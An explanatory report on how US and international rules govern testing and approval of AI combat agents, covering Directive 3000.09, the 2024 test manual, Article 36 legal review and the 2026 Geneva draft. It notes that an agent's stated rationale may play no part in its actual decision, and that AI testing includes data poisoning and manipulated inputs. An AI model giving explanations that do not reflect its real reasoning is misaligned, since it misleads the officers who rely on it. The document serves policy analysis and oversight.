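# Testing, Regulation and Interpretability Requirements for Combat Agents Before Deployment

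## What is a combat agent, and what does it mean to approve one?

A combat agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that chooses actions in pursuit of a military goal. It may control a weapon or vehicle, or advise the people who do. To approve one for combat, officials must accept, on evidence, that it will do its job without unacceptable harm within its operating envelope, which is a stated range of places, conditions, targets and tasks. Militaries have long approved aircraft and missiles on similar terms, but combat agents are harder to approve because many of them learn their behaviour through training instead of following instructions a programmer wrote, and some decide what to attack, which used to be a person's decision.

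### Three cases

In May and June 2025 an AI agent called Centaur flew a Saab Gripen E fighter jet in mock air combat over the Baltic Sea. It manoeuvred against another Gripen beyond visual range and told the human pilot when to fire, according to its developer, the European defence company Helsing (2025). A safety pilot stood by on all three flights, according to the trade site Airframer. The US Air Force plans to fly uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, alongside crewed fighters, and two firms are developing the mission software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. One of them, Shield AI, announced a first test flight over the Mojave Desert in *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026). An agent trained to fly such an aircraft has no safety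 pilot on board, so more depends on what testers learn beforehand.

A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area before it dives on a target. Many wait for a target that a person has already picked, but a munition that picks its own is a harder case. Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, can circle for up to two and a half hours. *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021), a commentary in the law journal WJLTA, places it between the usual categories of autonomy because its operators commonly programme the objective in advance, but the long wait leaves part of the outcome open. Russia's V2U drone goes further. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, ranks it as the closest any country has come to a drone that takes a goal and works out the route, the target and the manner of the strike.

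The third case is a decision-support agent, which proposes strike options but releases no weapon; a person gives the order. A large language model is a network trained to predict text, and an agent is such a model wrapped in software that gives it memory, tools and a loop in which it can act, observe the result and act again. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) opens with this example. A decision-support agent still counts as a combat agent because a commander with four minutes and three options is choosing from a list the agent drew up.

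### Who selects the target

The most widely used definitions of autonomy in weapons come from US policy and depend on the operator's role in selecting targets. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Journalists and diplomats often use looser terms for the same distinctions, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches to the official ones: a human is "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the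 loop" for supervised ones, and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous depends on what counts as a specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not. So a loitering munition is semi-autonomous when an operator sends it against four vehicles on a screen, and autonomous when sent against any vehicle of that type in a valley. *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that a munition does not become autonomous by circling until the right moment to hit a target a person has designated.

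A weapon's category therefore depends on how it is used as much as on its hardware. The US defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended" to engage, so a machine that could do more can still qualify. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, gives the example of C-RAM, a defence against incoming rockets and mortar shells that fits several of the definitions depending on its mode. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, starts from the complaint that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

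Software that directs weapons from a distance is the most disputed case. The US directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. CSIS objects that officials still picture the drone or the missile when they apply the directive, although the software commanding the drones may soon select the targets. CSIS proposes counting as an autonomous weapon any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one. Even that wider definition would exclude an agent that only proposes strike options, provided that the officer who approves them really selects the targets. The definitions may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

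These categories don't depend on how sophisticated the machine is. A munition that dives on any radar signal of a certain frequency could run a very short program and still be autonomous, while Centaur, with a far more complex controller, left firing to a pilot. How much a weapon decides is a separate question from how it came to decide that way, and the second matters more for testing.

### Programmed and learned controllers

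A programmed controller is a set of written instructions. For example, one instruction might make an aircraft break left whenever a closing missile is less than 10 kilometres away. A reviewer can find that line, ask whether 10 is the right number, and predict what the aircraft will do at 9 and at 11. Mistakes in large programs can be hard to find, and the parts can interact in unexpected ways, but a patient engineer can trace each behaviour back to something a person wrote.

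A learned controller is a mathematical function, *a* = *f*(*s*; *θ*), where *s* is the sensor data, *a* is the resulting action or label, and *θ* is a set of adjustable numbers called weights, of which there may be millions or many more. Programmers write the general form of *f* and a training procedure that sets *θ*. When the controller learns from labelled data, the procedure feeds it examples, such as images that people have marked "tank" or "truck", and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. Reinforcement learning uses no labelled answers. The agent acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward, perhaps +1 for shooting down the opponent and −1 for being shot down. The procedure then shifts the weights towards values that raise the expected total reward. The designers choose the reward and the simulator, but the agent learns its manoeuvres through training.

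Centaur learned through reinforcement learning with self-play, training against versions of itself so that its opponents improved as it did. Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* cites a Helsing executive as saying that the version in the June flight had gathered the equivalent of 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours. That figure measures the amount of practice, not skill, and the practice took place in simulation, with any errors the simulation contains.

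A reviewer who opens the code of such a controller finds the arithmetic of *f* and a long file of weights. No line of code states a rule about breaking left. If the agent has something like one, it is spread over many weights, each of which also contributes to other behaviour. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, that small changes in input can produce chaotic changes in output and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee behaviour. A tester therefore cannot safely assume that an agent that behaves well at 9 and 11 kilometres will also behave well at 10. Even developers cannot interpret the internal mechanisms of the largest models, so evaluators mostly choose inputs and observe the outputs, a method that Richard and colleagues call inherently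 incomplete.

The gaps matter because models in combat will receive inputs that were missing from their training. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Department of the Air Force, treats it as certain that fielded models will meet such conditions and behave in unanticipated ways. Its example is an image model that mislabels an object it was not trained on. If the label is used in a targeting decision, the error may kill people.

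### From first tests to the field

The US Air Force traditionally approves an aircraft or missile after two stages of testing. The programme office first writes a master plan with thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points. Developmental testing then checks components, and later the assembled system, against the technical requirements in the contract. For aircraft, the main concern at this stage is safety of flight. A system that fails goes back to its engineers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing, in which ordinary crews use it under conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. This stage tests whether a unit can accomplish its mission with the system. A system that fails returns to developmental testing. One that passes is cleared for fielding, though the National Academies committee notes that full capability may come years later.

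The military service that wants a weapon is responsible for its developmental and operational testing. Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for operational testing and approves the test plans of the largest programmes. The service must also arrange a legal review, in which lawyers check whether the weapon complies with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. This review begins before testing ends. Weapons that need a special approval called senior review undergo a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before fielding.

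Fielding a weapon means making it available for real operations, rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. For semi-autonomous weapons, that decision is made through the ordinary acquisition system. Most other autonomous weapons also need senior review, and the exceptions are mainly supervised defensive systems. In that review, three top Pentagon officials must agree before formal development begins, and three must agree again before fielding. Once the weapon is in service, commanders must use it in ways consistent with its testing and approval.

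Richard and colleagues separate testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria. They separate both from the decision to field a weapon, in which an authority, usually outside the test organisation, weighs the evaluation alongside operational need, cost and schedule. If the need is urgent, an official can field a weapon even when its test results are middling and accurately reported.

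This route suits a product that stays the same after it passes. Learned models need repeated retraining as conditions change. The National Academies committee concluded that the old process, which clearly separates developmental from operational testing, was not designed for these models and fails when applied to them. In 2023 the committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to test and sustain AI.

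### The assurance case

Test reports alone do not show that a weapon is fit for use, because someone must still explain why results from a test range should hold in a war. An assurance case is a structured argument that does this. Kapusta and colleagues define it as an argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Their framework's top-level claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks". Because the scope is part of the claim, a case made for one desert does not support using the system in a city.

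For a hypothetical munition that finds and attacks radars, the claim is that it will dive on a civilian truck in fewer than 2 of every 100 flights in a certain desert region. The evidence is that testers flew it 300 times over a desert range with a radar and several trucks below, and it never dived on a truck. The argument is that these results carry over because soldiers will receive the same munition with the same software, and the trucks, ground and heat on the range resemble those in the region.

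Now suppose that many drivers in the region mount radio masts on their cabs, and that no truck on the range had one. The claim may then be false, because the trucks on the range don't represent the trucks in the region. The testers recorded all 300 flights accurately, and a second team could repeat the trials and get the same result, so an auditor who checked only the records would find nothing wrong.

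Richard and colleagues hold that test evidence supports a claim about the fielded system only as far as the test article, conditions, sampled points and measures each correspond to real use. The munition's tests could fall short on any of these. The contractor might update the software after the last flight, or the war might begin in the dust season. The trucks on the range might all have been parked, while those in the region move in convoys. The testers might have counted dives on trucks but not on buses. Richard and colleagues consider the argument connecting evidence to claims the weak point for language-model agents in command posts, even where the claims and evidence are sound.

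### Adaptability and interpretability

People use "adaptable" for two different properties of a combat agent. An agent may cope with conditions or opponents that differ from those in its training, while its weights stay fixed. Airframer reports that testers varied speeds, angles and starting positions on Centaur's third flight to see whether it could do this. The agent itself may also change after approval, because engineers retrain it on new data or because it keeps learning in service. Usage is not settled, so it is clearer to call the first property "adaptability" and the second "change after approval". Kapusta and colleagues apply "adaptability" to systems that learn and evolve over time. They observe that a system's performance can shift after deployment because of learning and updates or because the scenario changes, and they call for renewed checks in both cases.

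Coping with new conditions and changing after approval call for different evidence. Testers can examine coping before approval by exposing a fixed agent to conditions it has not encountered. A later change to the agent raises the question of whether the approval still covers it. In practice, improving how an agent copes can put its approval in doubt. When an agent copes badly with a new camouflage pattern, the usual remedy is to retrain it, which produces an agent with different weights from the one that passed. A language-model agent with a lasting memory makes coping and changing harder to separate, because what it stores on Monday can alter what it recommends on Friday without anyone modifying the software.

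Interpretability and explanation are also distinct. Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out how a system's inner workings produce its behaviour. An explanation is an account, for a user or a reviewer, of why the system produced a particular output. Suppose a planning agent recommends a strike on a bridge and adds that a supply convoy will cross it at four in the morning. An officer can usefully check the convoy against other intelligence, but the sentence about the convoy is itself an output of the network. It can be true and persuasive and still have played no part in producing the recommendation, which might have come from a learned tendency to rank bridges first. Finding that tendency would require examining the network's inner workings or running careful experiments on it.

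Kapusta and colleagues use explainability to cover both a short explanation of what an agent did and an account of the mechanism behind it. They say explainability can help users avoid some mishaps and engineers diagnose failures. A short, accurate explanation may be enough for an officer with little time, but an engineer who wants to know whether the bridge habit will return in the next war needs the mechanism. The U.S. Department of Defense directive calls for technologies that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", but it doesn't specify which kind of explanation a developer has to provide.

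## What must a weapon show before the United States approves it?

The main US rule for combat agents that control weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It replaced a 2012 directive and applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not. Developers must meet most of its requirements through testing, and some weapons must also pass two reviews by top officials. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, called the new version "not a major policy change" and said it prohibits no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

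The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or platforms without weapons. An uncrewed jet that carries only cameras is therefore exempt until it is armed, however independently it flies.

### What testing has to support

Every weapon under the directive must go through verification and validation, which means checking that engineers built it to its specification and that the specification fits the intended use. It must also go through realistic developmental and operational testing. Together with training and doctrine, these measures must "provide sufficient confidence" of three things:

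- The weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures.
- It completes engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intended. If it can't, it stops or gets further input from an operator before continuing.
- It is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

For a munition that hunts radars, testers would have to include an enemy who switches the radars off and sets out decoys. They would also have to check what the munition does when its search time runs out or the wind carries it outside its assigned area.

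The Department of Defense defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, because a weapon could otherwise achieve the lowest risk by never firing. "Failure" includes operator error, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations, so a munition that dives on a decoy has failed even if every component worked as intended.

Under the 2012 directive, testing was meant to "ensure" the three results. The newer phrase, "provide sufficient confidence", is more accurate, since no number of flights can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war, but someone has to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The new wording probably wasn't meant to lower the standard, given Horowitz's description of the changes and the fact that the 2023 section on testing still opens with the aim "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

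The directive sets no numerical thresholds, such as a maximum rate of unintended engagements, a minimum number of trials or a required level of statistical confidence. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must oversee research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive doesn't specify any. The Under Secretary also oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the parts of a weapon that do not use AI, but for the AI has the harder job of helping to turn the Pentagon's ethical principles into testable requirements.

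A single permitted error rate would not suit every weapon. A ship may be lost if its gun fires too late, whereas a munition that delays over a valley loses only one target. The directive therefore ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. The disadvantage is that each programme proposes its own numbers and officials decide whether to accept them. If a developer claimed that its munition would dive on a civilian truck in fewer than 2 of every 100 flights, the directive would not establish whether that rate was low enough.

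Whichever purchasing route a service uses, testers must check the weapon's resistance to cyberattack, analyse behaviour that nobody anticipated, and verify that any AI is robust "according to design requirements". Those requirements are written for the programme, so an agent could pass partly because they left out conditions such as dust storms. Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data. Reprogramming helps when the enemy changes tactics, but it means the weapon in service may soon differ from the one that passed. The directive has separate rules for such modifications.

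### The two senior reviews

Three officials must approve a weapon in senior review before its formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the approval before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

For the largest programmes, formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. Officials at this stage therefore judge a design and a set of plans, and must verify different things from the officials who review the weapon before fielding.

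| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training let them do so |
| Limits on engagements | The design keeps engagements within the intended time and area, or makes the weapon stop or get operator input | No separate item |
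| Risks to non-targets | The design and the concept for using the weapon account for them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security protections are in place, along with monitoring for changes in conditions, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests that include enemy action | Tests assess performance in such conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough |
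| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and the controls are easy to understand |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles and its responsible-AI plan | Deployment and use will be consistent with both |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Before a weapon is fielded, the officials must verify that tests "assess" its performance and reliability, but the directive doesn't state what the results must be. The only thing that tests must "have demonstrated" is quick reprogramming. The officials can refuse a weapon that performed badly, but neither its developer nor the public can learn from the directive what score would be good enough.

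The requirement for human judgment is also open to interpretation. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not require a person to approve each attack. An officer might exercise that judgment by choosing a valley, a time and a type of vehicle, then let the munition select the individual vehicles. The reviewers decide whether this is enough for a particular weapon.

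The AI principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Some of these are fairly specific. "Reliable" means that an AI capability has explicit uses and is tested for them throughout its life. "Governable" includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The responsible-AI plan, which dates from 2022, is in worse shape. In April 2026, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were incomplete, according to a count by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The Pentagon had aimed to complete 76 percent by fiscal year 2025. The division that supports the plan had filled three of its ten posts, and the Pentagon had tracked finished tasks but had not developed measures of responsible AI itself.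 Officials also acknowledged that AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which covers the same audit. Senior reviewers therefore have to verify that a weapon is consistent with a plan that the Pentagon has not finished and cannot yet measure well.

A working group helps the reviewers. Its members come from the offices for policy, acquisition, research, law, AI and operational testing, and from the Joint Staff. It can also advise a service on whether a weapon needs senior review.

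Outsiders know little about how officials apply these criteria, so it is hard to judge whether the reviews are demanding in practice. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the complete review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Breaking Defense reported that officials later told groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that they could not comment on specific weapons. The title of DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) indicates that the department was still saying little that October.

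### Which weapons skip senior review

Four classes of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against attacks that come too fast or in great numbers, provided that they select only materiel targets, meaning equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
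- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some jammers.

Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and approval through the ordinary acquisition system. Acquisition guidance must also require the programme to document why the weapon is exempt. The programme should do this before formal development and again before fielding.

For example, a gun on a crewed warship might detect incoming missiles and fire at them by itself while a sailor watches and can stop it. The gun is autonomous, but the directive exempts it because it is supervised, fires only at missiles, and defends a crewed ship against attacks that may leave only seconds to respond. It would lose the exemption if the navy also meant it to fire at swimmers near the hull, or if the sailor could no longer stop it. It would keep the exemption on an uncrewed ship, because the directive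 exempts that kind of defence as well.

A loitering munition that searches a valley for a certain model of armoured vehicle is not exempt, because it is autonomous and is not defending a base, a vehicle or a ship. The service that wants it must therefore obtain both senior approvals. For the first, the service might present a design that limits each search to 40 minutes and a marked area, an explanation of how the munition will avoid attacking buses and farm trucks, and a plan for testing it against decoys. For the second, the service would need the test results, trained operators, a completed legal review and a way to monitor changes in the valley, such as refugees arriving in vehicles that the munition has never encountered.

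If the developer adds a mode in which an operator picks each vehicle, the munition still needs senior review as long as the service also plans to use the autonomous mode. If the service fields it only to attack vehicles that an operator has picked, it counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from that review. Commanders may not later use it autonomously without specific approval. Compliance depends heavily on discipline in the field, because the software can already pick its own targets and changing a setting may be enough to let it do so.

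The rules for a decision-support agent that ranks possible targets for an officer, but releases no weapon, depend on whether it is built into a weapon. If it is a separate planning tool, the directive does not apply, because the tool is not a weapon system. It needs no senior review and does not have to meet the directive's testing rules. If the same function is built into a weapon, that weapon could count as semi-autonomous, since the definition includes systems that cue targets to operators or prioritise targets that operators have selected. It would then have to meet the testing rules but would still be exempt from senior review.

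### What the 2024 manual adds

The directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out. Some of the missing detail is in the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which took effect in December 2024. The manual covers AI-enabled systems in general, so it can apply to a target-ranking tool that the directive doesn't cover.

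Much of the manual concerns data. Developers use a training set to adjust the model and a validation set to check its progress and tune the training procedure. They share a further test set with the testers. The manual also requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the others and that developers never receive. This set must represent real operations and contain some examples unlike those in training. For example, if drivers in a war zone mount radio masts on their trucks, testers who know about the masts could include such trucks in the independent set without the developer preparing for them.

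The manual also requires test plans to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. For a model that labels vehicles as military, with TP standing for correct military labels, FP for civilian vehicles labelled military and FN for military vehicles missed, the formulas are:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of military vehicles but also labels 5 percent of civilian vehicles as military. On a test set with 100 of each, it labels 90 military and 5 civilian vehicles as military, so its precision is about 95 percent. In a valley with 100 military and 2,000 civilian vehicles, the same model labels 90 military and 100 civilian vehicles as military. Its recall is still 90 percent, but its precision falls to about 47 percent, which means more than half of the vehicles it would mark for attack are civilian.

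This is why the manual has testers set criteria for whether the tests are adequate. It suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the place where the system will operate. It does not give a minimum for either measure, or for precision and recall. Like the directive, it lets each programme set its own pass marks.

Operational testers must also evaluate whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance range, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to react. Testers must evaluate interpretability, which the manual defines as the degree to which humans can interpret the model's decisions, but the manual doesn't specify how to measure it.

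Live-fire testing, which traditionally examines how well a weapon destroys its targets and survives attack, must include attacks on the AI, such as poisoning its data and deceiving it with manipulated inputs. Testers may simulate conditions that are too rare or dangerous to stage. The manual also directs test organisations to seek contract terms that give them access to the developer's training data, methods and weights. Without such terms, a contractor could hand over only a finished model, and testers could not check how much their test data overlap with the training data.

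The manual's largest gap is that it excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Centaur learned to fight through reinforcement learning, and large language models are generative AI. The manual's procedures therefore suit an image classifier in a munition far better than an AI fighter pilot like Centaur or a language-model agent that proposes strikes.

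The directive still requires operational testing for an armed jet with a learned pilot, but the testers have to work out more of the method themselves. A language-model planning tool that is not part of a weapon falls outside both the directive and the manual's procedures, although other Pentagon policies may apply.

### Waivers and reports to Congress

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews if there is an urgent military need. Any of the three under secretaries involved or the Vice Chairman may request a waiver. The Department of Defense directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last.

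A waiver removes the requirement for senior approval and the checks that go with it, but the separate rules on testing and the services' duty to arrange legal reviews still apply. Three senior officials would no longer have to verify that work before troops receive the weapon, and pressure to cut it short is likely to be strongest in an urgent programme.

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, available in AGORA, now requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though the Secretary may add a classified annex. The requirement also applies to any later directive that replaces 3000.09. The same section adds legal reviews to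 the information that an earlier act requires in reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The notice can arrive after troops have begun using the weapon, and the section gives Congress no power to block it. The section also does not require notice when a service decides that a weapon is exempt. For example, officials who classify a munition as semi-autonomous need no waiver and do not have to tell the committees under this rule. Congress may therefore be less likely to learn of a disputed classification than of a declared emergency.

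### The June 2026 order

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It didn't list any clauses to change. The order was for an update, although some accounts describe it as a review or a rewrite. The White House also required a review of the directive every year.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. By early December 2026, no updated directive or announcement of a delay was publicly known. The memorandum expressly rescinded National Security Memorandum-25 and its associated guidance, but did not itself cancel or amend the 2023 directive. That directive is therefore the latest known version and presumably remains in force, unless the Pentagon has replaced it without publishing the new one.

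The manual may change too, though this is less certain. It draws its authority from the directive and other Pentagon policies, and the memorandum does not mention it, but the White House ordered agencies to bring all relevant policies into line once new guidance appears. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing national-security AI within 120 days, or by 3 October, and for a plan that includes an AI test range if Congress funds it. Either could eventually help with testing the kinds of AI that the manual leaves out.

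The memorandum could lead the update to loosen or tighten the requirements for approval. One of its aims is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean shorter tests or fewer reviews. But it also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The current directive measures an AI's robustness against its design requirements. If the update adopted the broader definition, developers would have to provide some evidence of how a weapon performs outside its intended conditions, which could make testing harder.

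Senator Ruben Gallego is concerned about speed. In a letter to the Secretary a week after the order, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. An enemy might cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon, so that an allied country would close its bases or airspace to US forces. Gallego also asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by recommendations from decision-support systems, which the current directive covers only when they are part of a weapon.

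The update also follows a dispute over who may restrict military AI. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Under such terms, government reviewers would decide whether a weapon had been tested well enough, and a supplier that disagreed could not withhold its model. The reviewers apply a Pentagon directive that the department can revise or waive. Some members of Congress want to put rules for autonomous weapons into law.

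## What do international law and other governments require?

International law requires most countries to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although governments have discussed one at the United Nations for more than ten years. Britain, NATO and China have issued rules or principles, only some of which are binding.

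### Article 36 legal review

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol, including the United Kingdom, Russia and China. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined. According to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), US lawyers have nevertheless reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, and Directive 5000.01 now requires these reviews. US lawyers ask much the same question as lawyers elsewhere, but the Pentagon can change the directive by itself.

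The reviewer must determine whether using the weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers usually take this to cover normal or expected use, not every conceivable misuse. Approval can be conditional, so a reviewer might approve a munition for open desert but not for towns, which would set part of its operating envelope.

Each state reviews its own weapons. Article 36 doesn't specify who should do the review, what evidence the reviewer needs or whether anyone else may see the result. Two states could therefore buy the same munition and reach opposite conclusions about its legality without having to explain the difference.

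Two rules of the law of war cause most of the difficulty for combat agents. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

A soldier with a rifle makes both judgments at the moment of firing, so the rifle's reviewer mainly has to check that it can hit what the soldier aims at and that its bullets do not cause injuries the law forbids. An autonomous munition takes over part of telling targets from civilians, so its reviewer has to know how often it gets this wrong. If the munition uses machine learning, that error rate has to come from trials and applies only to similar conditions.

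Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, describes a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. A model with near-perfect accuracy on clean test images could still fail there. Callahan works for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in AI testing, but the legal point holds regardless. Nobody can judge whether a learned system distinguishes civilians from fighters well enough to meet the legal standard without knowing what errors it makes in stated conditions.

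### What a lawyer needs from a tester

Suppose a munition searches a valley for one model of armoured troop carrier, and its developer reports that it classifies vehicles with 96 percent accuracy. The reviewing lawyer can do little with this number. It treats a missed troop carrier, which is a military failure, the same as a bus mistaken for one, which could lead to an unlawful attack. The lawyer needs the rate of attacks on civilian vehicles, broken down by conditions. A tester might supply these hypothetical results:

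| Conditions | Encounters with civilian vehicles | Mistaken attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Dusk with dust | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| All trials | 700 | 13 | 1.9% |

The overall rate would meet a requirement of fewer than 2 mistaken attacks per 100 encounters. But a munition may pass many civilian vehicles in one search. If it passes *n* of them before finding a target, and attacks each by mistake with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is:

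1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 30 civilian vehicles, the chance is about 6 percent in daylight and 84 percent at dusk. The overall rate gives 43 percent, which is far too high for daylight and far too low for dusk. A lawyer who saw the separate rates could approve use in daylight and refuse it at dusk, while one who saw only the overall rate might approve or refuse both.

Mistakes are rarely independent. A munition that misclassifies one bus as a troop carrier will probably misclassify every bus of that design. The lawyer therefore also needs results for each kind of vehicle, including some that engineers might not think to separate. Armies sometimes build armoured ambulances on the same chassis as troop carriers. If the developer labelled both as "troop carrier", an attack on an ambulance would appear in the test report as a success. The lawyer should ask for trials with ambulances that display a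 red cross, and with troop carriers whose crews are surrendering.

To assess proportionality, the lawyer needs to know how far the warhead's blast reaches and whether the munition can detect people near its target. If it can't, the commander has to estimate the harm to civilians before launch, and that estimate must still be accurate when the munition strikes. A road beside a school may be empty at launch and full of children 40 minutes later, so the lawyer might approve a ten-minute search but not a longer one.

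The tester should also report which software version the munition flew with and what it did when conditions went outside its limits. No treaty sets an acceptable error rate, so even with a complete report, the lawyer still has to weigh the rate against the military need and the harm that other available weapons would cause.

Callahan argues that a simple accuracy score cannot measure how well a decision-support agent judges proportionality. Callahan suggests giving the agent scenarios, such as a command post near a school. Testers would record whether it proposes a smaller munition or a different angle of attack, and whether it advises against striking when the harm would be excessive. This would produce useful evidence, but someone has to decide which responses are correct, and experienced military lawyers can disagree about what is excessive.

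### The Geneva draft

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They gave the drafting work to a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). Between 2024 and 2026 the group held 30 days of formal meetings under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch. On 4 September 2026 it adopted by consensus a report containing "a set of elements of an instrument". The report is not a treaty, and the group had no mandate to negotiate one.

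The report covers any combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, in a way that results in loss of life. This definition is based on what a system can do, whereas US policy defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is intended to engage. According to an automatic UN transcript, In den Bosch explained before the adoption that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on a system's purpose. A munition with its autonomous mode switched off might therefore count as semi-autonomous under US policy and still have the capability described in the report.

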